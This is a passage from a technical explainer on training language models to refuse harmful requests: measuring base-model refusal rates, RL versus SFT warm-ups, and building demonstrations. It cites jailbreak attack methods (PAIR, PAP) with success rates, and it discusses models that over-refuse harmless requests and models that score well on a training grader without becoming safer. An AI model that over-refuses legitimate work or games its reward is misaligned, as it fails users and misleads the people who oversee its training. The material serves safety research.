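The lesson applies only partly to refusals. In Countdown, the habits themselves earned no reward but made correct answers more likely, and the unprimed Llama learned something under RL before it levelled off. For the wifi request, refusing is both the behaviour and the correct answer, so a demonstration with the wrong outcome would show the model complying. Gandhi and colleagues' result suggests that a developer could use examples that sometimes reach a poor decision to teach a model to consider possible harm, then correct its decisions with RL. But if every example considered the harm and then gave the instructions anyway, the model might still never sample a refusal for RL to reward.

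### Evidence from safety training

OpenAI published deliberative alignment, the best-known safety method with a warm-up, in December 2024 and used it for its o-series reasoning models. The helpful-only starting model wrote the demonstrations with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and OpenAI removed the policy from the prompts before SFT. A reward model, which also had access to the policy, filtered the demonstrations and later scored answers during RL.

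OpenAI found that o1, one of the resulting models, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. These models differ in far more than their safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warm-up. OpenAI also ran ablations, which can isolate a stage's effect by removing one stage at a time. *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese commentary that reproduces the paper's introduction, quotes the conclusion that supervising the model's reasoning "provides a strong prior" and that RL then refines the reasoning. The introduction doesn't give the size of either effect.

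That conclusion gives both stages a role, but it doesn't imply that RL alone would have failed to teach refusals. The warm-up in deliberative alignment is also unusual because it must teach the model to reason from OpenAI's own policy when the policy is no longer in the prompt. A model that has never read a policy will hardly ever refer to its particular rules in a sampled answer, so the strong argument for a warm-up applies well to teaching the policy. It applies less well to teaching refusal, because a model can refuse without knowing any particular policy.

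*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also trains open models with SFT and then GRPO, but takes its demonstrations from stronger reasoning models. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts. Using stronger teachers complicates any test of the warm-up, because the student receives information that a model trained only by RL never gets. The student could therefore end up safer even if RL had no difficulty finding refusals. OpenAI's way of generating demonstrations largely avoids this problem.

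In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used a stronger model to write the warm-up demonstrations, but for only 100 harmful prompts. In each demonstration, the model assesses the request, identifies and explains the malicious intent, refuses, and offers a safe alternative. They then ran RL, using 1,000 to 3,000 prompts for the smaller models, with rewards for safety reasoning, the absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and usefulness.

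They compared their method with several others, including one that uses no safety demonstrations. In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL using only a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless. During training, they wrapped each prompt in a template with instructions to consider safety first and guidance on how to word a refusal. They report large improvements in fewer than 200 RL steps.

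The table shows Sun and colleagues' safety scores, out of 100, for direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The three starting models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so they had already learned by SFT to imitate its reasoning. Their sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 | 76.7 |
| SFT only | 89.5 | 56.9 | 77.3 |
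| RL without demonstrations (Zhang and colleagues) | 88.6 | 86.6 | 92.7 |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 93.8 | 92.0 | 95.0 |
| Warm-up, then RL with four rewards (Sun and colleagues) | 99.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

RL without demonstrations raised the smallest model's score from 33 to 89, about as far as SFT did, and easily beat SFT on the two larger models. This is evidence against the claim that refusal RL always needs a warm-up. But it is consistent with the theory, because none of these models started near zero. If a model gave a safe answer to every request 33% of the time, about 96% of its groups of eight answers would contain both safe and unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues' reward also recognised refusals by matching phrases from the model's initial answers, which could only work if the model already refused sometimes.

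The method with a warm-up scored best, but the warm-up may not be the reason. Sun and colleagues also changed the reward, the choice of training prompts and the way they combined safety training with mathematics and coding. The GRPO row is also hard to interpret, because in the main text they describe its reward but not whether training started from the original model or from one that had already had SFT.

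On the larger models, SFT alone raised the scores by only about five points at 7B and less than one at 14B. If those scores were measured straight after the 100-prompt warm-up, as seems likely, the warm-up itself added little safety to these models. It could still have helped by making the structured reasoning common enough for RL to reward. The finished models reasoned more safely. On a benchmark that judges the reasoning as well as the answer, the 7B model's combined score rose from 31.7 to 78.0. Without the reward for safety reasoning, it reached only 52.1, so that reward accounted for much of the gain.

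In another ablation, Sun and colleagues compared two ways of choosing prompts for RL. After the warm-up, they sampled several answers to each candidate prompt, discarded the prompts that the model already handled well, and favoured those of moderate difficulty. The total reward rose and settled during RL with these prompts, but did not converge with randomly chosen ones. A warm-up therefore doesn't guarantee that RL will converge, because the model's answers to a prompt still have to differ in quality.

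Training reward of this kind is weaker evidence than tests of the finished model's safety. A grader computes it on the training prompts, and a model can learn to score well on those without becoming safer on other requests. It is especially unreliable for judging a warm-up. Sun and colleagues reward the model for writing an explicit safety assessment, and their demonstrations teach it to write one. A warmed-up model would therefore start with a higher reward even if its final answers were no safer. A fair comparison would train models with and without the warm-up long enough to see whether the difference in reward lasts, then test them on new requests with a different judge.

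Other studies test whether RL adds anything to SFT, rather than whether RL needs SFT first. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports broad and consistent safety gains from RL on reasoning models. By contrast, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that Gemini models trained with SFT alone scored much like the production versions on safety tests. If that holds for other models, the warm-up may sometimes produce most of the safety behavior.

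### An experiment that seems to be missing

The most important case for the strong argument is a raw base model that almost never refuses and is trained to refuse by RL alone. No one appears to have published an experiment that starts from such a model, with a measured refusal rate close to zero, and runs refusal RL on it.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) comes close in one respect, because its models include a Llama variant that had its refusals deliberately removed. In the study, one model plays both an attacker, which writes harmful prompts, and a defender, which answers them. But the published refusal rates, about 25% for the ordinary Llama model and 7% for the variant, measure how often the attacker declined to write a harmful prompt, which is a fault in that role. Llama had also already been trained as an assistant,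 so it was not a raw base model.

Without this experiment, the case for a warm-up at very low refusal rates rests on the mathematics and on Razin and colleagues' results from other tasks. These make it very likely that RL would stall if a model refused almost no requests, but they don't show how low the refusal rate has to be for that to happen in practice. The threshold could be much lower than the two-option model suggests, because learning to refuse one request may make the model more likely to refuse others. In the safety experiments, models already gave safe answers to a third or more of harmful requests, and RL succeeded without demonstrations. There is little evidence for refusal rates between these extremes, where whether a warm-up is needed probably depends on the number of rollouts and the mix of prompts.

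A direct test would start with several models with known refusal rates, from nearly zero to perhaps 20%, and train copies of each with SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL. The starting models would write their own demonstrations, as in deliberative alignment, so that a stronger teacher could not explain the result. The test could also include two warm-ups based on Gandhi and colleagues' controls, one on ordinary helpful answers of the same length as the refusals and one on answers that weigh the harm but often reach the wrong decision. If the helpful answers worked as well as real refusals, the benefit would come from learning the format of a reply. If the answers with wrong decisions worked as well, developers could worry less about whether every demonstration reaches the right one.

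## Measuring how often a model refuses before safety training

RL without a warm-up has worked on models that already gave safe answers to a third or more of harmful requests, but it would almost certainly stall on a model that never refuses. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the starting model refuses. This takes a few thousand sampled answers, far fewer than an RL run uses, but the result depends heavily on the prompts, the prompt format and how refusals are counted.

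### Sampling the answers

The prompts should cover every category in the safety policy, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and should resemble the ones planned for RL. A single public benchmark can mislead. In *SafeEvo*, the base model Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the requests in AdvBench and 34% of those in HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. It did so for 61.5% of the requests in a third set, which are harmful but worded to look innocent.

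A base model also needs some text to mark where the request ends and the answer begins, and small changes to that text can affect how it responds. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in Gemma's official chat format, but gave usable answers once they slightly altered the speaker labels. In the discussion under their post, they report that Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when they added an opening sentence about an assistant that gives helpful and polite answers. The measurement should therefore use exactly the format that RL will use, including any opening text.

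The sampling temperature also affects the measured refusal rate. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. A model that would refuse a request in 30% of samples can then appear never to refuse it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 answers to each of 876 harmful prompts from four safety-trained models, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, five samples at the same temperature disagreed on 5% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 24% at temperature 1.

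Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on temperature. That is enough to find whether a model usually refuses, but not to detect a refusal that occurs once in a hundred samples, so measuring a refusal prior takes many more. The developer should record the number of refusals for each prompt as well as the overall average. They should also run some harmless requests in the same format, because if the model refuses those just as often, its refusals aren't a response to harm.

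### Counting the refusals

The simplest method searches the start of each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It misses refusals that are worded differently, such as an answer that says breaking into a neighbour's wifi is illegal and suggests asking the neighbour instead. It also wrongly counts some compliant answers as refusals. For example, the phrase list in Du, Li and colleagues (2025), *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, includes "I don't", so an answer that began "I don't usually do this, but here are the steps" would count as a refusal.

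Phrase lists detect refusals most reliably in chat models with greedy decoding. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, which is higher than RL normally uses, 43% of samples on refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal phrase. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase lists less reliable for reasoning models.

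Refusals are also harder to measure in base models, which often repeat the prompt or continue past the answer and write the user's next message. *SafeEvo* cuts each output where the next turn begins, removes any repeated prompt and classifies the first 150 characters. Even so, its classifier counted 88 of Llama-3-8B's 159 answers on HarmBench as refusals, while a separate safety classifier counted 77 of the same answers as harmful, so at least six were counted as both. Some of these may have opened with a refusal and then helped anyway.

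A model grader can read the whole answer, but it needs careful instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that simply asking a 70-billion-parameter model to sort answers into refusals and compliance worked poorly. The model had trouble with answers that gave a warning and then complied, and with refusals that only offered alternatives. They rewrote the instructions so that the grader reasoned before giving a verdict, then tested it on 120 examples, half of them refusals and half of each kind deliberately difficult. The grader got 118 right. With so few examples, its true accuracy on that mix could range from about 94% to over 99%.

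Even an accurate grader can badly overstate a low refusal rate. Suppose it mistakes 2% of compliant answers for refusals, and the model refuses 0.1% of the time. The grader will report a refusal rate of about 2.1%, and about 20 of every 21 answers it marks as refusals will be compliant answers. When refusals are rare, a person should read all the answers that the grader marked as refusals, plus a random sample of the others to look for missed refusals.

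The developer also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Some base models respond that they don't understand the request or can't do it, which Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal". To predict whether RL will work, the developer needs to know the probability that the model gives an answer RL would reward, so the measurement should use the RL grader. The developer can then read those answers to check whether they are refusals worth strengthening.

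### What a sample can and cannot rule out

If a model refuses with probability p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.01 and n = 300, that is about 5%, so finding no refusals in 300 samples shows only that the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. More generally, the 95% upper limit after zero refusals in n samples is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples. When there are some refusals, the uncertainty can be given by a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For 21 refusals in 300 samples, it runs from about 4.6% to 10.5%.

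An average refusal rate can hide categories in which the model never refuses. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts in each of ten categories, samples 15 answers per prompt, and finds that 210 of the 3,000 answers, or 7%, are refusals. The table shows one way those refusals could be spread across the categories. Its last column assumes that every prompt in a category has the same refusal rate.

| Category | Refusals in 300 samples | Refusal rate | Groups of eight with mixed rewards |
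|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 120 | 40% | 98% |
| Self-harm | 60 | 20% | 83% |
| Threats | 24 | 8% | 49% |
| Drugs | 6 | 2% | 15% |
| Six others, including hacking | 0 in each | 0% | 0% |

If the model refused every prompt 7% of the time, about 44% of groups of eight responses would contain both refusals and other answers. With the distribution in the table, only about 25% would, and none of those would come from the six categories with no refusals. During RL, the model would learn quickly from the weapons prompts and might learn nothing directly from the wifi request.

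With no refusals in 300 samples, the true rate in the hacking category could still be 1%, or it could be one in a million. A 1% rate would give mixed rewards in about 8% of the category's groups, which RL could probably use, while a rate of one in a million would give almost none. Estimates for single prompts are even less certain, since no refusals in 15 samples is compatible with a rate as high as 18%. The 1% limit also applies only to the average over those 20 prompts. Estimating the rate for hacking requests in general would take more prompts, because more answers to the same prompts wouldn't help much in estimating the rate for others.

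Real categories differ this much. Larsen found that safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B complied with 46% of requests for copyrighted text. Its verdicts were unstable on most of these prompts but stable on all 15 self-harm prompts.

### What base models already do

Kissane and colleagues found that language models can refuse harmful requests before fine-tuning, although many researchers in 2024 assumed that models learned to refuse only in fine-tuning. They tested the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B on 100 harmful requests, using greedy decoding and a list of phrases to identify refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests, and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, built from the most likely token at each step, so the refusal rate in sampled answers could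 be higher or lower.

The researchers also tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful requests gives a "refusal direction". When the researchers added a chat model's refusal direction to the base models' activations, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals, but removing it from LLaMA 1 did not.

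Later work found much weaker transfer the other way, from base model to chat model. Du and colleagues removed the base model's refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which still refused 95% of harmful requests. Removing the chat model's own direction cut refusals to 1%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the base and chat models' refusal directions in OLMo-3-7B, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build a largely new refusal mechanism in some models, even if the base model can respond to it. This doesn't settle whether RL needs a warm-up, since RL can reward a sampled refusal whatever mechanism produced it.

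Few papers report refusal rates for recent base models. *SafeEvo* appeared in October 2026, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024. The lowest rate it reports, about 16%, seems to come from an instruction-tuned Mistral model, which the researchers used because the base version did not reliably follow the prompt format. The newest base model with a relevant measurement is OLMo-2-1B, from 2025. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that this model showed little refusal behaviour on 60 harmful prompts, while the SFT version refused nearly all.

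| Base model | Harmful prompts | Scoring | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | JailbreakBench | Phrase list | About half | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | HarmBench | Classifier on the opening | 55% | *SafeEvo* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HarmBench | Classifier on the opening | 61% | *SafeEvo* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | Phrase list | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-1B | AdvBench | Model grader | Few | Labunets |

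Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related, but their refusal rates differ by 34 percentage points. Much of the gap may come from differences in the prompts and scoring. A developer can't safely rely on a published refusal rate, even one for the same family of models.

A low refusal rate may also mean that the base model hasn't learned to reply, rather than that it can't recognise harm. An and colleagues found that untuned base models rarely gave valid responses even to ordinary instructions. They then fine-tuned the models on responses without the requests, mixing 100 to 500 refusals into sets of 1,000 responses. The models learned to refuse harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals, and refused harmless requests at similar rates. Because the training examples didn't show which request each refusal answered, the models must have matched refusals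 to requests using knowledge from pretraining. However, the refusals included an explanation of the policy behind them, so the training data did indicate what kind of request to decline.

### Chatbot answers in the pretraining text

One explanation for these refusals is that web text collected since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 contains many chatbot answers, including refusals. A base model trained on this text will predict that an assistant declines harmful requests. The Qwen and Gemma base models that Kissane and colleagues tested did often refuse in the style of a chatbot.

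But chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 1 was trained on web pages from before ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt statements. People also decline requests, so a base model can learn refusals from ordinary human writing. Recent web text doesn't guarantee frequent refusals either. OLMo-2-1B seldom refused even though its training data presumably included some chatbot answers, but its small size may be part of the reason.

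Differences between older and newer models are hard to attribute to chatbot text because developers have also changed their pretraining data in other ways. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the data for Qwen and Gemma may have been filtered or may include text written by models. Developers can also change the data to make base models safer. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), harmful completions fell from 44% to 11%. A clean test would train two copies of a model, one with chatbot answers in its data and one without, and compare their refusal rates.

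### Base, helpful-only and distilled models

Raw base models vary the most in how often they refuse before safety training, from a few percent or less to over half. Their refusals are also the most sensitive to prompt format and the most likely to be incompetent.

A helpful-only model probably has the lowest prior of the three, because it was trained only to comply. There seem to be no published measurements of a true helpful-only model, and the closest substitutes are chat models with apparently light safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, so it refused at most about 30%. The model's developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained. A model with no safety training could refuse far less, though it may have learned some refusals if its instruction data came from another chatbot.

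A distilled reasoning model can learn some refusals from the stronger model it was trained to imitate. The distilled models that Sun and colleagues started from already gave many safe answers, which suggests a refusal rate well above zero before safety training, although a safe answer isn't always a refusal. The grader should judge the final answer, since the model may consider refusing in its reasoning and then comply.

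### From a measured rate to a choice of method

No experiment has established a refusal rate above which a warm-up is unnecessary. The suggestions below are inferences from the sampling arithmetic and the few available results.

If the model refuses at least 5% of the time on most prompts in every category, about a third of groups of eight rollouts will contain a refusal, and direct RL is worth trying first. If the rate is below 0.1%, 48,000 rollouts would contain fewer than 48 refusals at that initial rate, and a short warm-up will probably take less compute than running RL until the model refuses more often. Between these rates, a pilot RL run can help decide. If the share of groups with mixed rewards rises within the first few hundred steps, the model is learning from the refusals it already produces.

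For a category with no refusals in 300 samples, the developer could draw 3,000 before deciding, which takes as many rollouts as 375 groups of eight. When some categories have high refusal rates and others have no refusals, as in the example above, the developer could run the pilot only on the categories with refusals and then measure the others again. If refusals begin to appear in the others, the training has carried over, and RL may not need demonstrations for them. Otherwise, a warm-up could concentrate on the categories that still have none.

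A high refusal rate doesn't always favour direct RL. If half of a base model's answers claim not to understand the request, and the grader accepts them as refusals, RL will strengthen the wrong kind of answer. A warm-up could then improve how the model refuses, even though it already refuses often enough for RL.

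## Making the demonstrations

A developer who has sampled 3,000 answers to hacking requests without finding a refusal can't collect demonstrations by sampling more answers the same way. The developer can instead ask the model to correct its first answer, add a safety policy to its prompt, or send the requests to a different model that already refuses.

### Revising the model's own answers

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, obtains refusals from a helpful-only model by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers. In the wifi example, the model first complies. The researchers then ask it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, they ask for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model produces an answer that advises against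 the plan. Finally, the researchers pair the rewrite with the original request and discard everything in between, so the demonstration looks as if the model had declined straight away.

The method works because a model that complies with nearly every request also complies with a request to remove the harm. The model only has to recognise the problem when asked about it, even if it wouldn't refuse unprompted.

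Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and generated another 140,335 with a language model. For each prompt, the helpful-only model critiqued and revised its answer four times in a row. Each round followed a principle chosen at random from the 16 in a written "constitution". The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers included worked examples of both in its prompt. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they also trained it on two of the helpful-only model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

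The first revision usually removed most of the harm. A preference model gave each later revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. The critiques were less reliable. In an example about stealing from a grocery store, the third critique was that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although the answer already did. Leaving out the critiques made little difference for the largest models but lowered the harmlessness of smaller models' revisions. The critiques are not included in the training data, so an inaccurate one matters only if it makes the revision worse.

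Bai and colleagues also valued variety in the revisions, because the main purpose of this supervised training was to reduce exploration in RL. They found that using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores but did make the revisions more diverse, which provided more kinds of answer to compare during RL.

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better response at each step, to test what RL added. After the supervised stage, the model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained by RL on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. RL with feedback from a language model then made it significantly more harmless than both the supervised model and the one trained on human judgements.

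The model trained on human judgements went straight from pretraining to RL and still ended up more harmless than the model trained only on revisions, which is evidence against the need for a warm-up. Bai and colleagues had put a supervised stage before RL in earlier work, but they dropped it here for the models trained on human judgements because it had helped little compared with RL. All their runs with AI feedback started from the model trained on revisions, so those runs can't show how well the same RL would have worked without that warm-up.

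Anthropic has since replaced the short list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much fuller description of the values and behaviour it intends its models to have. The company uses the text in training.

### Adding a policy to the prompt, then removing it

*Context distillation* trains a model to behave without an extra prompt as it does with one. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the extra prompt.

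Yuan and colleagues used this method for the supervised stage of safe completions, following the earlier recipe for deliberative alignment. Each training request belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or hate speech, and each category has a written policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add the category's policy to the request, with an instruction to consult it before answering.
2. Give the result to a reasoning model and record both its reasoning and its answer.
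3. Have a second model, which can also see the policy, discard the examples with unsafe answers.
4. Train on the original request, without the policy, followed by the recorded reasoning and answer.

In one example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in their bag. In the recorded reasoning, the model identifies this as a request for help with theft, notes that the policy disallows such instructions, and plans a short refusal. It then declines, explains that hiding goods and leaving without paying is against the law in most places, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. Nothing in the training example shows that the model was given a policy when it wrote this.

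The reason that prompted behaviour becomes the default can be seen from what SFT minimises. Let x be the request, c the policy and y an answer. The developer samples y from the model's distribution given both, π0(y | c, x), and trains the model to make y more probable given x alone. The average loss is lowest when

π(y | x) = π0(y | c, x)

for every answer. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time with the policy and 0.1% of the time without it, perfect training would produce a model that refuses 90% of the time without it. Discarding the unsafe answers moves the target closer to 100%. The model can no longer read the policy, so it has to reproduce the policy's effect from its parameters. When the recorded reasoning cites the policy's rules, training also teaches the model to recall them.

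Dropping the prompt doesn't cause the mismatch that hampered RL in *RULE*, because SFT can imitate text from any source.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much prompted behaviour remains once the prompt is removed. One of their tasks was to classify text from three datasets, two of them about hate speech. Llama-3.2-3B got 30.7% right with no special prompt and 69.5% with a prompt that other researchers had optimised for the task. After context distillation, it got 83.3% right without the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 70.7% to 75.3% with the prompt and to 77.2% after distillation. Both models did better after distillation than with the prompt, perhaps because training also gave them practice at the task. The result shows that a model can absorb a prompt's effect almost completely in 50 training steps, although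 classifying text isn't the same as refusing.

Ye and colleagues also point out a weakness of fixed demonstrations. The student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it begins an answer badly, it has seen no demonstration of how to recover. In their alternative, the student answers without the prompt. The teacher, which sees the prompt, computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

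This alternative brings back part of the original problem when refusals are rare. It averages over the student's own samples, so the push towards refusing is again multiplied by p, the student's probability of refusing. In the two-option model, if the student refuses 0.1% of the time and the teacher 90%, the push on the refusal's logit is about 0.009, compared with 0.001 for RL and 0.9 for SFT on the teacher's answers. Fixed demonstrations are therefore the better choice until refusals become fairly common.

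Context distillation also depends on the policy making the prompted model safer, which it doesn't always do. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct a detailed set of safety rules and asked it to reason from them before answering. When they disguised harmful requests with misleading justifications, the model complied with 62% of them, up from 19% without the rules. For Deepthought-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, the rules reduced compliance from 49% to 27%. A developer should measure the prompted model's refusal rate before generating thousands of demonstrations with it.

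### Copying another model's answers

If the starting model can't follow a policy well, a stronger model can write the demonstrations. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5 turn the questions into instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals, and then checked the responses by hand.

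The student also learns habits that the developer may not want. When asked for a list of the worst insults, GPT-3.5 replied that, as an AI language model, it was programmed to avoid insulting language. A student trained on this answer learns another company's stock phrase and that company's decision to refuse a request that a novelist or a content moderator might reasonably make. Ordinary instruction data can also teach such habits without the developer noticing. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals although nobody added safety examples.

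The teacher's mistakes carry over too. A developer can filter out harmful answers with a judge, as Yuan and colleagues did, but a judge that checks only for harm will pass every unnecessary refusal. The judge therefore needs to check for both under the developer's own policy, and someone should search the data for phrases that recur suspiciously often.

### A poor and a good demonstration

Suppose a user asks for a text message that looks as if it came from their grandmother's bank, so that she will send them her PIN. Here are two invented demonstrations for this request:

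| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Poor | I'm sorry, but as an AI language model I cannot assist with that request. |
| Good | A message that poses as her bank to get her PIN would be fraud, even within a family, so I won't write it. If you're helping her manage her money, her bank can explain how she could give you authorised access. |

The poor answer is safe, but it would fit any harmful request, so it doesn't show the model what was wrong with this one. The good answer names the harmful part of the request and offers help with a legitimate purpose the user might have. A demonstration for a reasoning model would also include the reasoning that leads to this decision, for example that impersonating the bank is the problem and helping a relative with her account isn't.

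*Refuse without Refusal* tested these differences by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers between runs. The models were then tested on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of them after training on stock refusal phrases alone. Adding an explanation after the phrase lowered this to 39%, but putting the explanation first raised it to 60%. With the phrase removed, the model answered 71%. In a separate comparison of explanations, it answered 80% after training on ones that named the requested action and 66% after training on ones that referred only to "such a request".

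All these versions of Llama complied with at most 6% of the direct harmful requests in two test sets. Explanations made more difference when the requests were disguised or adversarial. Across four sets of such requests, a Mistral model complied with 27% on average after training on stock phrases, and with about 15% after training on explanations, whether or not they included a stock phrase.

Explained refusals can be misgraded in the RL stage. Some of the best demonstrations in this experiment contained no phrase such as "I can't", so a reward based on a list of refusal phrases would count them as compliance. RL would then remove what the warm-up had taught. Before training, the developer should run the RL grader on the demonstrations and look at any that score badly.

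### How many of the examples should be refusals

In a 2023 experiment, Bianchi and colleagues mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture. Harmfulness fell with as few as 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, about 9% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts.

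Later work with newer models found a similar trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeated the method with 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B then refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B about 75%, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), increasing the refusals from 100 to 1,000 lowered the attack success rate only from 70% to 60%. Adding more refusals of the same kind may therefore do little to stop determined users, and may make the model more cautious with other users.

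Across studies, the share of safety examples varies enormously:

| Training data | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, 500 added | 500 | 20,000 | 2% |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| *Refuse without Refusal* | 256 | 1,024 | 20% |
| Bai and colleagues | about 731,000 | about 271,000 | 73% |
| Jin and colleagues | 500 | 0 | 100% |

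These shares aren't directly comparable. Jin and colleagues started from models that could already hold a conversation and didn't need ordinary examples to learn the format of a reply. Most of the others started from base models, which did need them. Many of Bai and colleagues' revisions also discuss a sensitive topic instead of refusing, so their 73% isn't a share of refusals. A developer is therefore better off testing a few mixtures, with harmless prompts in every test, than copying a percentage.

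The lower end of the range makes more sense for a warm-up. Bianchi and colleagues wanted a finished model, so their examples had to make it refuse reliably. Before RL, the model only has to refuse often enough that most groups of rollouts contain both refusals and other answers.

The form of the requests matters as well as their number. Bianchi and colleagues compared training on questions, such as how to break into a house, with training on instructions to write a guide to doing it. Models trained only on questions complied more often with harmful instructions. A mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone, so phrasing the requests in several ways is a simple precaution.

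### Detailed rules or worked cases

A developer who generates demonstrations from a policy also has to decide how to write the policy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website hosted by the class. A model trained on a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse, while one that had seen how similar cases were decided might ask who owns the website and whether the code would work against real targets.

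They compared the two approaches using 500 harmful requests in twelve categories. For one dataset, the model reasoned from detailed rules for the request's category, as in deliberative alignment. For another, it reasoned from a brief instruction, such as to respect social norms and the law, together with a few worked cases. A third dataset paired every request with the same one-line refusal. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B on each dataset and tested them with two kinds of attack. In PAIR, another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the target model answers it. PAP supplies a misleading justification for the request. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

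| Demonstrations | LLaMA, PAIR | LLaMA, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 19 | 84 | 49 |
| One-line refusals | 37 | 9 | 51 | 6 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| Reasoning from cases | 30 | 12 | 79 | 31 |

Training on cases beat training on detailed rules in all four comparisons, though by only one percentage point for Deepthought under PAIR. It also preserved more of the models' helpfulness on harmless prompts. LLaMA answered 88.0% of the prompts in XSTest before training on cases and 85.2% after. One-line refusals gave the best protection in three of the four columns, but they made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately.

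The prompt with cases also had much shorter rules, so the improvement could have come from the cases or from removing the long list. Testing detailed rules with cases, and brief rules without them, would separate the two explanations. Both models were small, and a larger one might apply a long policy more sensibly. Yuan and colleagues used written policies for GPT-5 and reported gains in both safety and helpfulness.

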